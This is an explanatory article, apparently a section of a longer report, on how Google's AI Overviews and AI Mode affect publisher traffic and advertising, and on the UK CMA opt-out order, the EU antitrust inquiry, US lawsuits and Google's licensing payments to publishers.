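In the browser experiment, links cited in AI Overviews produced only about 8% of clicks. Doubling that would recover less than half of the visits websites lost to the summaries. Google published no click figures with its October announcement, so the effect of the latest changes is unknown.

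### Advertising in longer conversations

Search advertising brought in $102.9 billion in the United States in 2024, nearly 40% of all US internet advertising revenue, according to figures cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. Google has a strong reason to keep AI answers from reducing that revenue.

Reid told Tech Brew that people who write longer queries are "specifying more of their intent", which creates new ways to target ads. For example, a hotel with cots could place a higher value on reaching someone who mentions a baby.

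A conversation can also show when someone moves from learning to buying. An advertisement for a particular model fits poorly after "What's the difference between an induction hob and a ceramic hob?", better after "Which of those is cheaper?", and better still after "Can I get one delivered by Friday?" In AI Mode, the context already connects these questions, whereas Google would have to work out that separate keyword searches belonged together.

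Google has used several kinds of advertising around AI answers:

- **Ads above or below an AI Overview.** These work much like ordinary search ads, and Google kept them when it introduced the summaries.
- **Ads within an AI Overview.** Google had expanded these to more devices and countries by late 2025, according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan.
- **Direct offers.** An advertiser can offer a discount to people whose search suggests it would persuade them. In Reid's example, a hotel offers free breakfast to a family but not to a business traveller who would have paid anyway.

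Reid presents the free breakfast as a benefit to both sides, and it does benefit that family. But the same system lets the hotel withhold the discount from people who would book without it. A business traveller who describes the trip in detail could therefore unknowingly get a worse deal than someone who mentions children.

The evidence on ad clicks is mixed. In the experiment, people clicked ads equally often with and without AI Overviews, but only about once in 50 searches, so a moderate change would have been hard to detect. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reported a 68% fall in the click-through rate of ads in 2025, along with a 61% fall for ordinary links. It later found early signs of recovery. Seer tracked rates over time, so its figures also reflect changes in the ads Google shows and the searches people make. If Google shows ads to more people who aren't ready to buy, the rate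 can fall while the number of ad clicks stays the same.

If AI Overviews reduce free clicks but not ad clicks, Google is in a much safer position than publishers. A shop that loses free visits might even buy more ads to replace them.

### The UK requirements

In early June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary results. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would extend the controls to other countries.

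The opt-out also covers AI Mode and Discover, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). Google must credit publishers with clear links in its AI results and let them stop it from using their content to fine-tune (further train) AI models. It has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. In June, Google was testing the opt-out with a limited number of UK sites and planning a dashboard to show publishers which of their pages appeared in AI results. By late October, it had expanded the opt-out, according to Abu-Fadel.

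Before the new rule, a publisher that limited Google's use of its pages risked losing ordinary search visits. The rule removes that risk and strengthens publishers' position in negotiating payment, but it may do little to bring back readers. If ten websites explain how to prune roses and one opts out, Google can still write an AI Overview from the other nine. The site that opted out still appears below the summary and loses its link inside it. Agarwal and Sen make a similar argument and add that opting out could eventually harm a site's ordinary ranking if the two become connected, which the CMA's order forbids in the UK.

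An opt-out has more force when a publisher has something others can't easily replace, such as an investigation or its own product tests. It would also have more force if many publishers opted out together, but each would have a reason to stay in and collect the links the others gave up.

The CMA has proposed a separate requirement on user choice in Google's search services. It published the consultation responses on 26 October and was still analysing them, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026).

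### The European inquiry, US lawsuits and payments

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. CBINEWS reported that officials were concerned that publishers could not refuse this use, and that the investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI. A Europe-wide opt-out would let publishers refuse, but it would leave open whether Google should have paid for content it had already used.

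Publishers have had less success in American courts. Abu-Fadel reported that US District Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims from the education company Chegg and from Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. Those rulings concern competition law and don't settle whether AI Overviews reduce visits.

Google is also paying about 400 publishers, including the Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times, through its News AI licensing pilot. It is reportedly testing separate payments for content that appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode. These payments could replace some lost advertising income, but a publisher that gets a fee instead of a visit cannot turn that reader into a subscriber. Small sites may also struggle to get a deal, and Axios found that they had lost the most search traffic.
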